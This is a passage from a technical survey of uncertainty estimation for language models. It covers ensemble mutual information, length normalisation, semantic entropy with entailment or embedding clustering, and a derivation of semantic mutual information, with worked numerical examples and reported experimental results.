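Suppose we pick one of two coins at random, with heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and toss it twice. The first toss contributes 0.368 nats of mutual information. If it lands heads, the probability that we picked the 0.9 coin rises to 0.9, the chance of another head is 0.82, and the second toss contributes only 0.146 nats. By symmetry, the second toss contributes the same amount after tails, so the total is 0.514 nats. Keeping the weights equal after the first toss would give 2 × 0.368 = 0.736 nats, which exceeds the maximum for two coins, log 2 ≈ 0.693.

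Fixed weights describe a different experiment, in which someone picks a coin again before every toss. In an ensemble, this means switching to a randomly chosen model at every token. The gap between the fixed-weight and updated-weight totals grows with sequence length. For coins with chances of heads of 0.6 and 0.4, each toss contributes 0.020 under fixed weights, so 200 tosses total about 4.03. With updated weights, the total levels off just below 0.693, because 200 tosses are almost always enough to identify the coin.

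One can estimate the exact value by picking a model at random, having it write a whole answer, computing every model's next-token probabilities along that answer, and adding up the token terms with updated weights. Malinin and Gales give a more direct estimator. It divides the probability that the writing model assigns to its own answer by the average probability that all the models assign to that answer, then averages the log of this ratio over sampled answers. Both methods need answers written by individual models, whereas an ensemble normally writes one answer jointly.

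Malinin and Gales therefore proposed a substitute that takes less compute, which adds up token-level mutual information along the jointly written answers. They point out that it does not converge to the true value as more answers are sampled. Reverse mutual information avoids this problem because it is an expectation over the averaged prediction, so it can be estimated from jointly written answers alone.

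*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model's parameters are drawn afresh for every token. Under this assumption the fixed-weight sum is unbiased, provided that the averaged prediction also generates the answers. In the paper's experiments the original, unperturbed model generates them, so the estimate is still approximate. The paper justifies the assumption by arguing that drawing the parameters once for a whole answer is incompatible with generating text token by token. That seems too strong, since updating the weight given to each model only requires a running total of its log-probabilities.

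A better practical argument for fixed weights is that the exact mutual information would be useless for ranking questions with long answers. In a long answer, small differences in wording soon reveal which model is writing, so the exact mutual information would be close to its ceiling for almost every question.

### What the first experiments found

Malinin and Gales trained six speech recognition models, and ten translation models for each of two language pairs. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. An ensemble can average the models' probabilities at each token or over whole sequences. In the two-toss example, averaging at each toss gives two heads a probability of 0.25, while averaging over whole sequences gives 0.41. Only whole-sequence averaging matches the definition of sequence-level mutual information. *Uncertainty-Aware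 Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) notes that this method can also combine any models that one can sample from.

Averaging at each token nevertheless gave slightly better output. On English–German translation, it scored 30.1 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, compared with 29.9 for whole-string averaging and 28.8 for a single model. Malinin and Gales suspect this is because they generated output with beam search, which extends the most likely candidates one token at a time. They also used the beam-search candidates, weighted by probability, instead of random samples to estimate uncertainty.

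The surprise of the translation itself was a better way to find bad translations than mutual information. On English–German, surprise scored 45.8 and mutual information scored 27.3, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 100 is perfect. Entropy summed over positions scored 28.1. Malinin and Gales think entropy scored low because it includes the probabilities of tokens that the system did not write.

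Mutual information was more useful for detecting unusual inputs. The table shows the AUROC for telling ordinary English news sentences from four other kinds of input to the English–German system.

| Input | Entropy summed over positions | Mutual information, averaging at each token | Mutual information, averaging whole strings | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of read English | 0.660 | 0.732 | 0.581 | 0.750 |
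| English with scrambled tokens | 0.829 | 0.967 | 0.721 | 0.965 |
| French | 0.271 | 0.652 | 0.234 | 0.796 |
| German | 0.408 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.892 |

The models often copied French and German sentences straight into the output with high confidence, so entropy was lower for these sentences than for ordinary English. Disagreement between the models still helped identify them, but not always. When the English–French system received German, mutual information scored 0.389, well below chance, while reverse mutual information scored 0.678.

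Mutual information did much worse with whole-string averaging, even though that version matches the definition. Malinin and Gales say it is unclear why averaging at each token works better. Part of the reason may be that their formula mixes two sets of weights. The averaged prediction uses updated weights, but the average entropy subtracted from it uses the original ones. Suppose a prefix makes it almost certain that the first of two models wrote it. If that model puts almost all its probability on one next token and the other splits its probability evenly between two, the true mutual information is about zero, but the formula gives about −0.347.

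### What dividing by length does

The scores in these experiments also include a correction for length. Every token's probability is at most one, so a string's probability can only fall as it gets longer. As *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) notes, this makes longer responses look more uncertain. The usual correction, called length normalisation, averages the log-probability over the tokens instead of adding it up. In *LUMOS* (2026), for example, the score for an answer of $n$ tokens is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

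$$P_{\text{norm}}(a\mid q)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(a_i\mid q,a_{<i})\Big)^{1/n}$$

Length normalisation makes answers of different lengths comparable if uncertainty builds up at a roughly steady rate from token to token. But in an answer to a factual question, a single name or date may account for nearly all of the uncertainty. If one token has probability 0.1 and the others are certain, the normalised score is 0.32 for a two-token answer and 0.89 for a twenty-token answer, although both answers have probability 0.1.

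Normalised scores do not add up to one, so they are no longer probabilities of strings. In the example at the start, "Paris" had a probability of 0.48, and longer answers beginning with the same word shared another 0.12. Suppose all of this 0.12 belongs to "Paris is the capital of France", with one token per word. Counting the end symbol as a token, the normalised scores are $0.48^{1/2} = 0.69$ and $0.12^{1/7} = 0.74$. The longer answer scores higher although it is only a quarter as likely, and the two scores add up to 1.43. So adding the normalised scores of several wordings does not give the probability of their shared meaning.

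Length normalisation also changes what the sampling estimators converge to. Malinin and Gales describe the surprise and entropy estimators as identical in the limit, but this is only guaranteed without length normalisation. For example, suppose a model always writes "Paris", then stops with probability 0.9 and otherwise adds a full stop before ending. Without normalisation, both estimators converge to 0.325. If we divide each sample's estimate by its length, including the end symbol, the surprise estimator converges to 0.124 and the entropy estimator to 0.157.

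Even so, normalisation helped in nearly all of Malinin and Gales's tests. In one English–German comparison, it raised the surprise measure's score for finding bad translations from 30.7 to 46.6. The exception was French input, where normalisation lowered the AUROC of entropy from 0.637 to 0.271. Malinin and Gales suggest that the models disagree strongly when one word in a long sentence is not copied correctly, and that averaging over the sentence hides this disagreement.

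Later results are mixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found that normalisation made little difference to its own score, and the direction of the difference varied. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that normalised scores can still depend on length, so they regress the score on length and keep the residual. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* found that some automatic measures of correctness favour shorter answers, so an uncertainty score can look accurate just because it shares that bias.

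### Disagreement between adapters

Training ten large language models from scratch would be far too expensive for most researchers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper because it freezes the model and trains only a small addition, called an adapter, to some of its weight matrices. A matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ together contain far fewer numbers than $W$. Several adapters on the same frozen model form an ensemble.

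Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, trained five adapters of about 3.4 million parameters each for Mistral-7b, which has 7 billion. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so the chain rule wasn't needed. When the ensemble was trained on common-sense questions and tested on science and mathematics, many of its wrong answers had high entropy but low mutual information. Balabanov and Linander take this as a sign that the subject is harder for this kind of model. But it could also reflect gaps in knowledge that all five adapters share, since they build on the same frozen model.

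Zhang and colleagues avoid training by adding small random low-rank changes to a model's attention layers. They sum the uncertainty over all the tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of competition problems, the epistemic part had an AUROC of 0.829 for detecting wrong solutions, compared with 0.764 for the best competing method. On the easier GSM8K problems, it scored 0.783, below a competing method's 0.833. The aleatoric part scored 0.824 on MATH500, almost as high as the epistemic part, so separating the two seems to have added very little. The sums are not normalised for length, so some of the success may come from length if wrong solutions tend to be longer.

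In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) use mutual information to steer a search rather than to detect errors. Their system trains a model on a single mathematical problem while the model proposes solutions and a program scores them. Such training tends to settle on safe variations of solutions that already work, so they encourage exploration with a bonus for solutions on which five LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B disagree. Most tokens in code are routine and would dilute the average, so they average the mutual information over only the 7% of tokens where it is highest. *GUT* (2026) reduces the same dilution by averaging over short windows of tokens within a reasoning step.

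In pilot runs, the adapters became nearly identical within two or three rounds of training, and the disagreement score fell below 0.001. Riaz and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that pushes the adapters apart. With this term, the system's best solution was better than the baseline's on three of four problems. By the fifth round, the entropy over types of solution was about 0.98 nats, compared with 0.45 for the baseline. This suggests that disagreement is a useful signal for exploration, but it is harder to interpret as a measure of missing knowledge because the added term partly determines how much the adapters disagree.

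*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) examines how uncertainty changes while a model works through a problem. Grünefeld and colleagues say that no tractable estimator of mutual information exists for models of this size. Riaz and colleagues could compute it because they compared only five adapters, not every plausible setting of all the parameters. Grünefeld and colleagues instead use the squared length of the gradient of a token's probability to estimate how much that probability would vary under small random changes to the parameters. They combine this estimate with two aleatoric measures. They summarise each of the three by its averages over the early, middle and late parts of the text, the slope of a fitted line, and how well the line fits.

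They trained classifiers on these summaries to predict whether the final answer was correct, for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.807, and the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.801. Results were much less consistent on ProntoQA's logic problems, where the main classifier scored only 0.519 for one model. Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. The epistemic measure alone predicted correctness slightly less well than the aleatoric measures, so these results are not strong evidence that disagreement in particular predicts correctness.

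### Disagreement about wording

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. It compared the token entropies of small and large LLaMA models. If the small model was unsure of a token and the large one had almost no uncertainty, the paper labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. A method that used only the small model recovered these labels with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the small model's entropy alone. The paper also gives the example that a model may assign "lakes" a probability of only 5% in "Sweden has beautiful lakes", because "landscapes" and "cities" would fit just as well. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives a similar example from a reasoning problem. The first word of a sentence, "At", had a probability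 of 0.252, possibly just because other openings were also plausible.

Mutual information removes this kind of uncertainty if all the models spread their probability over the alternatives in the same way, but not if they spread it differently, as with the earlier pair of models that named Paris in different words and scored 0.693. A disagreement about the fact may not score any higher. If one model always answers "It's Paris" and the other always answers "The capital is Lyon", the mutual information over strings is still 0.693. The first token identifies the model that produced it, so the updated weights are entirely on that model before the city is named, and the disagreement about the city adds nothing.

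## Grouping answers by meaning

To count only disagreement about facts, a program has to decide which strings mean the same thing. Mistakes at this step carry over into every measure computed afterwards.

### Probabilities over meanings

Kuhn and colleagues start from a relation $E(s, s')$ that holds when answers $s$ and $s'$ mean the same thing in the context of the question. To sort answers into groups, $E$ must be an equivalence relation. Every answer must match itself, the order of a pair must not matter, and matching must be transitive, meaning that if $s$ matches $s'$ and $s'$ matches $s''$, then $s$ matches $s''$. Such a relation puts every possible string into exactly one group, called a semantic cluster.

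Since every string belongs to exactly one cluster, the semantic likelihoods $p(c \mid x)$, the total probabilities of the clusters, add up to one. They therefore form an ordinary probability distribution, and its entropy is the semantic entropy:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

In the earlier example, treating "Paris" (0.5) and "It's Paris" (0.4) as one answer lowered the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33 nats. The missing 0.62 nats (from the unrounded values) is uncertainty about wording. If $S$ is the answer string and $C$ is its cluster, the chain rule splits the entropy of the string into two parts:

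$$H(S \mid x) = H(C \mid x) + \sum_c p(c \mid x)\,H(S \mid c, x)$$

Given that the answer is Paris, its two wordings have probabilities 5/9 and 4/9, which gives an entropy of 0.687. The answer is Paris 90% of the time, so wording contributes 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.62 to the entropy over strings. This contribution is never negative, so grouping strings never raises the entropy, even when the grouping is mistaken. If the second answer were "Rome" and a program wrongly put it in the same cluster as "Paris", the semantic entropy would also be 0.33, so a low semantic entropy means little if the clusters are wrong.

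### Testing entailment in both directions

Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as the same if each entails the other. Sentence A entails sentence B if B must be true whenever A is. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

The program puts the question in front of each answer and passes the pair to an inference model, which classifies it as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-labeled sentence pairs. The program then swaps the two answers and runs the model again. The answers match only if the result is entailment both times.

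The first sampled answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, adds it to a cluster if they match, and otherwise starts a new one. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if they all have different meanings. Each comparison runs the inference model twice, but this takes little computation compared with generating the answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) report that sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether semantic entropy would be high. The classifier avoids almost all of the extra computation but detects errors less well than sampling does.

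Kuhn and colleagues checked the clustering by labelling 300 answers by hand from each of two datasets. The inference model's output matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, which contains questions about a given passage.

Even at these accuracy rates, errors can add up over several comparisons. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the program has to get nine comparisons right to put them in one cluster. If each comparison had an independent 7.3% chance of error, the program would do this for only 51% of such questions. The true figure is probably higher, because some sampled answers to trivia questions will be exact repeats. Accuracy also depends on how the answers are sampled. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical mixtures of words from the passage, and accuracy was only 61% in a check of 100 classifications.

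### Predicting wrong answers

In the original experiments, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model answered about 8,000 questions from each dataset. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten more answers per question and tested how well several scores identified the questions the model got wrong. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
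| Entropy over strings, normalised for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of clusters | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Simply counting the clusters worked fairly well on TriviaQA, where the ten answers formed 1.89 clusters on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The gain over string entropy was small. OPT is a weak model by current standards, with 50.6% accuracy on TriviaQA, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

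*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gain when models answered in full sentences. Averaged over 30 combinations of six models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and five datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised string entropy. The gap is larger than in 2023, probably because there are more ways to write a sentence than a short phrase. A version that uses only the share of answers in each cluster, without string probabilities, performed about as well.

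The method detects errors that Farquhar and colleagues call "confabulations", which are wrong and arbitrary claims, so a new sample may give a different answer. For example, when they asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If a model has learned a common misconception, it will give the same wrong answer every time, and semantic entropy will be low. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which a small model's answers to a mathematics question all agree on the wrong result. Better clustering would not help here, because the answers mean the same thing.

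Semantic entropy also mixes ambiguity with missing knowledge, so it would be high both for the Harry Potter film and for the birthday the model hasn't learned. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to separate the two, but they mention mutual information as another way to measure semantic uncertainty.

### When the order of the answers matters

One example in Farquhar and colleagues' paper is a false alarm. Llama 2 Chat 70B correctly answered that BSkyB's digital service launched on 1 October 1998. Its other samples gave either the same date or just the year. The program put the year and the full date in separate clusters, so it flagged the answer as a probable confabulation.

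The program was logically correct, because the full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date. Whether the difference matters depends on how precise an answer the user needs. A historian comparing launch dates may need the day, but the year would be enough for most people.

Intermediate answers such as "October 1998" cause another problem. True mutual entailment is transitive, but Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. Suppose it accepts "October 1998" as a match for both "1998" and "1 October 1998", but doesn't accept those two as a match for each other. The program compares new answers only with the first member of each cluster, so the result depends on which answer comes first. If "1998" has probability 0.6, "October 1998" has 0.3 and "1 October 1998" has 0.1, the possible results are:

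| First answer | Clusters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "1998" | {1998, October 1998} and {1 October 1998} | 0.325 |
| "October 1998" | All three together | 0 |
| "1 October 1998" | {1 October 1998, October 1998} and {1998} | 0.673 |

The answers and their probabilities are the same in every row. Kuhn and colleagues say that the effect of order was not a noticeable problem in practice, because most matches looked clear-cut when they inspected them. But they don't report how often a different order would have changed the clusters.

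There is no perfect way to avoid this. Merging all answers connected by a chain of matches would make the order irrelevant, but a long chain of near-matches might put answers with clearly different meanings in one cluster. If every pair in a cluster must match instead, "October 1998" could go with either of the other answers, and the rule doesn't determine which. Some measures avoid the choice by using graded similarities instead of clusters.

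### Answers that make several claims

Entailment in both directions is a very strict test when answers are long. Suppose a model writes a biography containing ten facts. It gets each fact right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and whenever it gets a particular fact wrong, it makes the same mistake. Two such biographies agree on 8.2 facts on average, but they agree on all ten only 14% of the time. The semantic entropy of the whole text is 3.25 nats, about the same as for a question with 26 equally likely answers, and it does not show which facts are doubtful.

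Sampling one sentence at a time does not solve the problem because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, one sample may describe a person's family and the next their profession, even if the model is sure of both facts. They instead split the text into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answered each question three times. For each question, they computed the semantic entropy of these answers and the original claim, then averaged the results over all the questions for that claim.

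They tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical material online. The method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than P(True), which shows the model several sampled answers and measures the probability that it calls the proposed one true. P(True) did slightly better only once the system refused to answer for the most doubtful 20% of claims.

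This approach seems sensible, but it was tested on only 150 claims. The score is also based on the model's answers to new questions rather than on its original text. A badly chosen question, such as one with several correct answers, could make a well-known fact look uncertain.

### Programs, judges and embeddings

Some outputs can be compared more directly than with an entailment model. For example, one can run two computer programs on the same inputs and put them in one cluster if all their results match. If each program always gives the same result for the same input, this is an equivalence relation, so the order of comparison can't change the clusters.

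The grouping here depends on which tests are in the set. Suppose one program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, while another excludes century years not divisible by 400. They agree on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but not on 1900. If the tests include no years like 1900, the programs end up in the same cluster. More tests make this less likely, but no finite set can rule it out in general. The comparison can also be too strict. For instance, it may separate two programs that return the same items in a different order, even when the user doesn't care about the order.

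For ordinary text, a general language model can be the judge. Farquhar and colleagues compared several models and chose GPT-3.5 because its decisions agreed well with human raters' and led to good error detection. Their prompt gives the question and both answers, and asks whether one answer semantically entails the other. Kossen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers but kept DeBERTa for short ones.

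A general model may identify Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens as the same person when a smaller inference model might not. But it can also miss an obscure alias and count one answer as two. The BSkyB example shows that a judge can also be too strict. Each comparison requires two calls to a model usually much larger than DeBERTa.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts close together. Using embeddings takes less computation because the encoder reads each answer only once, and comparing two lists of numbers takes almost no time. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) embed every answer together with its question and cluster the answers by distance. Each cluster has an actual answer at its centre, which users can read to see what the cluster represents. The program chooses the number of clusters by looking for clusters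 that are compact and far apart.

Raveendran and colleagues compared their embedding method with ordinary DeBERTa-based semantic entropy and several other scores, using four models of about 7 billion parameters on five datasets. Their method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations, but the differences were small. For Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B, the average gain over ordinary semantic entropy was about 0.004, while the reported standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.04. The embedding method had an advantage because they tuned its thresholds for AUROC separately for each model and dataset. Tuning requires questions with known answers, which ordinary semantic entropy does not need.

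As Raveendran and colleagues describe the clustering procedure, it uses a single cluster only if all the embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise uses at least two. Ten answers that all name Paris in different words would therefore have a positive entropy, an error that semantic entropy is meant to remove. The results show that embeddings can replace entailment for short answers without much loss, but not that they group answers more accurately.

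### Similar words, different facts

A more serious problem is that most embeddings capture the general topic of a text, so two answers about the same topic can have similar embeddings even if they contradict each other. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that comparing answers is now the weakest part of these methods. They say researchers have mostly worked on new formulas for combining the comparisons, while using comparison models built for other purposes.

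They tested these models on pairs of answers to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. For one test, they had a language model replace the key fact in a correct answer and keep the rest of the sentence, for example changing the author of *The Origin of Species* from "Charles Darwin" to "Alfred Wallace". For another, they paired the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question. The table shows the average similarity, along with the results for an encoder they trained themselves.

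| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Existing method | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 (sentence embedding) | 0.45 |
| Different facts followed by the same ending | No | 0.87 (the language model's internal state) | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | 0.29 (entailment model) | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | 0.27 (entailment model) | 0.57 |

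Hoche and colleagues attribute the low entailment score between short and long answers to the extra detail in the long ones. For example, "Charles Darwin" doesn't entail that he published the book in 1859. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score is an average over both directions. The long answer entails the short one, so an inference model that always gave this direction a probability of 1 would produce a score of at least 0.5. The model may also handle bare names poorly, because its training data consists mostly of complete sentences. The low score in the last row also suggests this.

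This problem matters even more when comparing models. If one model usually answers with a bare name and another adds the date of publication, clustering by entailment separates their answers. The mutual information then reflects a difference in style, even though the models agree about the fact.

To train their encoder, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions. Another language model compared these with the reference answers and marked them as correct or incorrect. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer. Correct answers to the same question should state the same fact, so the encoder learned to place two correct answers close together and an incorrect one further away. If $\phi_a$ and $\phi_+$ are the embeddings of the correct answers and $\phi_-$ is the embedding of the incorrect one, the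 loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \phi_a\cdot\phi_- - \phi_a\cdot\phi_+ + 0.2\big)$$

The loss is zero when the similarity between the two correct answers exceeds that of the mixed pair by at least 0.2. The incorrect answers came from the same question and often had similar wording, so the encoder had to distinguish them by their factual content. With one of the formulas that use the similarities directly, the average AUROC was 0.759, compared with 0.705 when the incorrect answers came from other questions and 0.650 when there were none. Leaving the question out of the encoder's input lowered the average only to 0.742.

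Hoche and colleagues tested the encoder with three text models and three models that answer questions about images, each on three datasets. Using it in seven existing scores improved performance in 120 of 126 comparisons. For semantic entropy, they put two answers in the same cluster if their similarity was above 0.5. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy with both ways of clustering. It also includes token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token in a single answer, which ignores meaning.

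| Dataset | Semantic entropy with entailment | Semantic entropy with new encoder | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.669 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 | 0.589 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.738 |
| ADVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.666 | 0.608 |
| OKVQA (images) | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.594 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Average | 0.610 | 0.726 | 0.640 |

The new encoder also reduced the time for comparing the answers to a question from about 1.2 seconds to 0.03 seconds. The most surprising result is that ordinary semantic entropy did worse than token entropy on all three text datasets, and slightly worse than chance on WebQuestions. By contrast, in Raveendran and colleagues' experiments on TriviaQA, the same kind of score had an AUROC of 0.791 for Falcon-7B-Instruct and 0.784 for Llama-2-7B.

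The difference may come from answer length. Raveendran and colleagues told their models to answer as briefly as possible, while Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length or form. The models also differed, so the comparison does not isolate length, but this explanation fits the finding that entailment models separate short answers from long ones. Asking for short answers may therefore bring much of the benefit without a new encoder. A language-model judge might too, since Farquhar and colleagues reached 0.790 with one on single-sentence answers, but Hoche and colleagues did not compare against such a judge.

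The new encoder is not always reliable either. Its average similarity was 0.45 for sentences with a changed fact and 0.57 for full sentences paired with bare answers. Both averages are close to the 0.5 threshold, so many individual pairs are probably on the wrong side of it. The tests used the same model and collection of questions as the training data, although they drew on a different part of the collection. A stricter threshold of 0.7 would have raised the AUROC of the version that counts answers from 0.724 to 0.751, but Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 to avoid tuning on the test data.

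Another concern is that the encoder might scatter incorrect answers even when they state the same thing, because it was trained using labels of correct and incorrect answers, and its training never treated two incorrect answers as a matching pair. That would make wrong answers look more uncertain and raise the AUROC without grouping meanings any better. Hoche and colleagues reply that the training objective contains only similarities between answers, and that the encoder never receives a correctness label as input. As support, they give an example in which two wordings of "Paris" have a similarity of 0.975 and two wordings of "Madrid" have 0.980.

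But those sentences contain almost the same words in a different order, so they are an easy case. A better test would use many pairs of incorrect answers that state the same thing at very different lengths. This test would be especially useful for studying disagreement between models, because two models that make the same mistake should end up in the same cluster.

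## Defining mutual information over meanings

If every possible answer belongs to exactly one semantic cluster, the formula for mutual information applies to clusters as it does to coin flips. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that the output in this formula can be a meaning instead of a string. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, write the formula out for computer programs. This seems to be the most direct reading of Kuhn and colleagues' suggestion.

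### From string probabilities to semantic mutual information

Let $\Theta$ be the choice of model and $Y$ the string that this model writes in answer to the question $x$. A fixed map $\varphi$ sends every string to its cluster, so the meaning of the answer is $C = \varphi(Y)$. Model $m$ gives the cluster $c$ the semantic likelihood $p_m(c \mid x)$, the total probability of the strings in it. Each model has a weight $w_m$, and the weights add up to one. The averaged cluster distribution is

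$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \sum_m w_m\, p_m(c \mid x)$$

Averaging the models' string probabilities first and grouping them afterwards gives the same result. Semantic mutual information is the entropy of this average minus the average entropy that remains once the model is known:

$$I(C;\Theta \mid x) = H\big(\bar p(c \mid x)\big) - \sum_m w_m\, H\big(p_m(c \mid x)\big)$$

Each entropy in the last sum is the semantic entropy of one model. Wei and colleagues call the first term "ensemble semantic entropy" and use it as their score, which therefore includes both disagreement between the models and uncertainty within each.

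As with any mutually exclusive outcomes, this difference equals the average KL divergence from each model to the averaged distribution, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' cluster distributions:

$$I(C;\Theta \mid x) = \sum_m w_m\, D\big(p_m(c \mid x)\,\|\,\bar p(c \mid x)\big)$$

The mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if all the models have the same probability distribution over clusters. With $M$ models, it can't exceed $\log M$.

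### Disagreement about meaning and about wording

Mutual information over strings is the sum of a part about meaning and a part about wording:

$$I(Y;\Theta \mid x) = I(C;\Theta \mid x) + I(Y;\Theta \mid C, x)$$

The proof splits the information an answer gives about the model into two parts. Learning only the answer's meaning cluster $C$ lowers the uncertainty about the model from $H(\Theta \mid x)$ to $H(\Theta \mid C, x)$. Learning its exact words $Y$ lowers it further, to $H(\Theta \mid Y, C, x)$. The two reductions add up to $H(\Theta \mid x) - H(\Theta \mid Y, C, x)$. Because $Y$ determines $C$, $H(\Theta \mid Y, C, x) = H(\Theta \mid Y, x)$, so the total is $I(Y;\Theta \mid x)$.

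The wording part can't be negative, so semantic mutual information never exceeds mutual information over strings. For the same reason, if a program wrongly merges two clusters, semantic mutual information falls or stays the same, and if it wrongly splits one, semantic mutual information rises or stays the same. Semantic mutual information equals mutual information over strings when every string has its own cluster, and it is zero when all strings share one cluster.

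For example, one model might answer "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. We pair it with each of three other models, giving both models in a pair equal weight.

| Second model | Over strings | Meaning part | Wording part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.1, "It's Paris" 0.8, "London" 0.1 | 0.107 | 0 | 0.107 |
| "Rome" 0.9, "London" 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0 |
| "Paris" 0.1, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.102 | 0.044 |

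In the first row, the averaged string probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.898. The two models' own entropies are 0.943 and 0.639, which average 0.791. The difference, 0.107, is the mutual information over strings. Over meanings, both models give Paris 0.9 and London 0.1, so the averaged distribution is the same as each model's own and the semantic mutual information is zero.

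In the second row, each model still has a semantic entropy of 0.325, because it gives one city 0.9 and another 0.1. But the averaged distribution is now 0.45 for Paris, 0.45 for Rome and 0.1 for London, with an entropy of 0.949, so the difference is 0.624. This equals 0.9 × log 2, because 90% of answers are Paris or Rome, which identify the model, while an answer of London gives no information about which model produced it.

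The third row has both kinds of disagreement. To compute the wording part directly, we have to update the models' weights once we know the meaning, just as we do once we know the beginning of a string. The first model names Paris 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, so after an answer of Paris their weights are 9/14 and 5/14.

The wording part covers only differences between answers with the same meaning. In the earlier example, one model always answers "It's Paris" and the other always answers "The capital is Lyon". These answers differ in both wording and meaning, and either difference alone would identify the model. The formula counts all 0.693 as disagreement about meaning and none as wording. This is what we want, since the models disagree about the capital. The semantic version also separates this pair from the pair whose models always answer "Paris" and "It's Paris" respectively,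 which scores zero.

Grouping by meaning could also solve the problem with long answers, where small habits of style reveal which model wrote the answer and push string mutual information towards its ceiling. It helps only if the clusters are broad enough. A strict entailment test tends to put almost every long answer in its own cluster, which makes semantic mutual information close to the string version.

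### A version for one given model

Semantic mutual information gives one number for the whole ensemble. For a single model $i$ that writes the answers, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, apply to clusters the sum of a model's own entropy and its expected KL divergence to the alternatives:

$$H\big(p_i(c \mid x)\big) + \sum_j w_j\, D\big(p_i(c \mid x)\,\|\,p_j(c \mid x)\big)$$

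The first term is the model's semantic entropy, which Aichberger and colleagues class as aleatoric. The second is the epistemic part, which could be called the semantic KL. In theory the weights $w_j$ come from the posterior. They consider this average particularly hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters, so in their experiments they estimate only semantic entropy and leave the second term to future work.

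Like the expected pairwise KL divergence, the second term can be infinite. If model $i$ gives a cluster a positive probability and model $j$ gives it zero, the log-ratio for that cluster is infinite, and so is the whole sum. This happens in the second row of the table, where one model answers Paris 90% of the time and the other never does. Mutual information avoids this because it compares each model with an average that includes the model itself. So $\bar p(c \mid x)$ is at least $w_m\,p_m(c \mid x)$, and the log-ratio can't exceed $\log(1/w_m)$.

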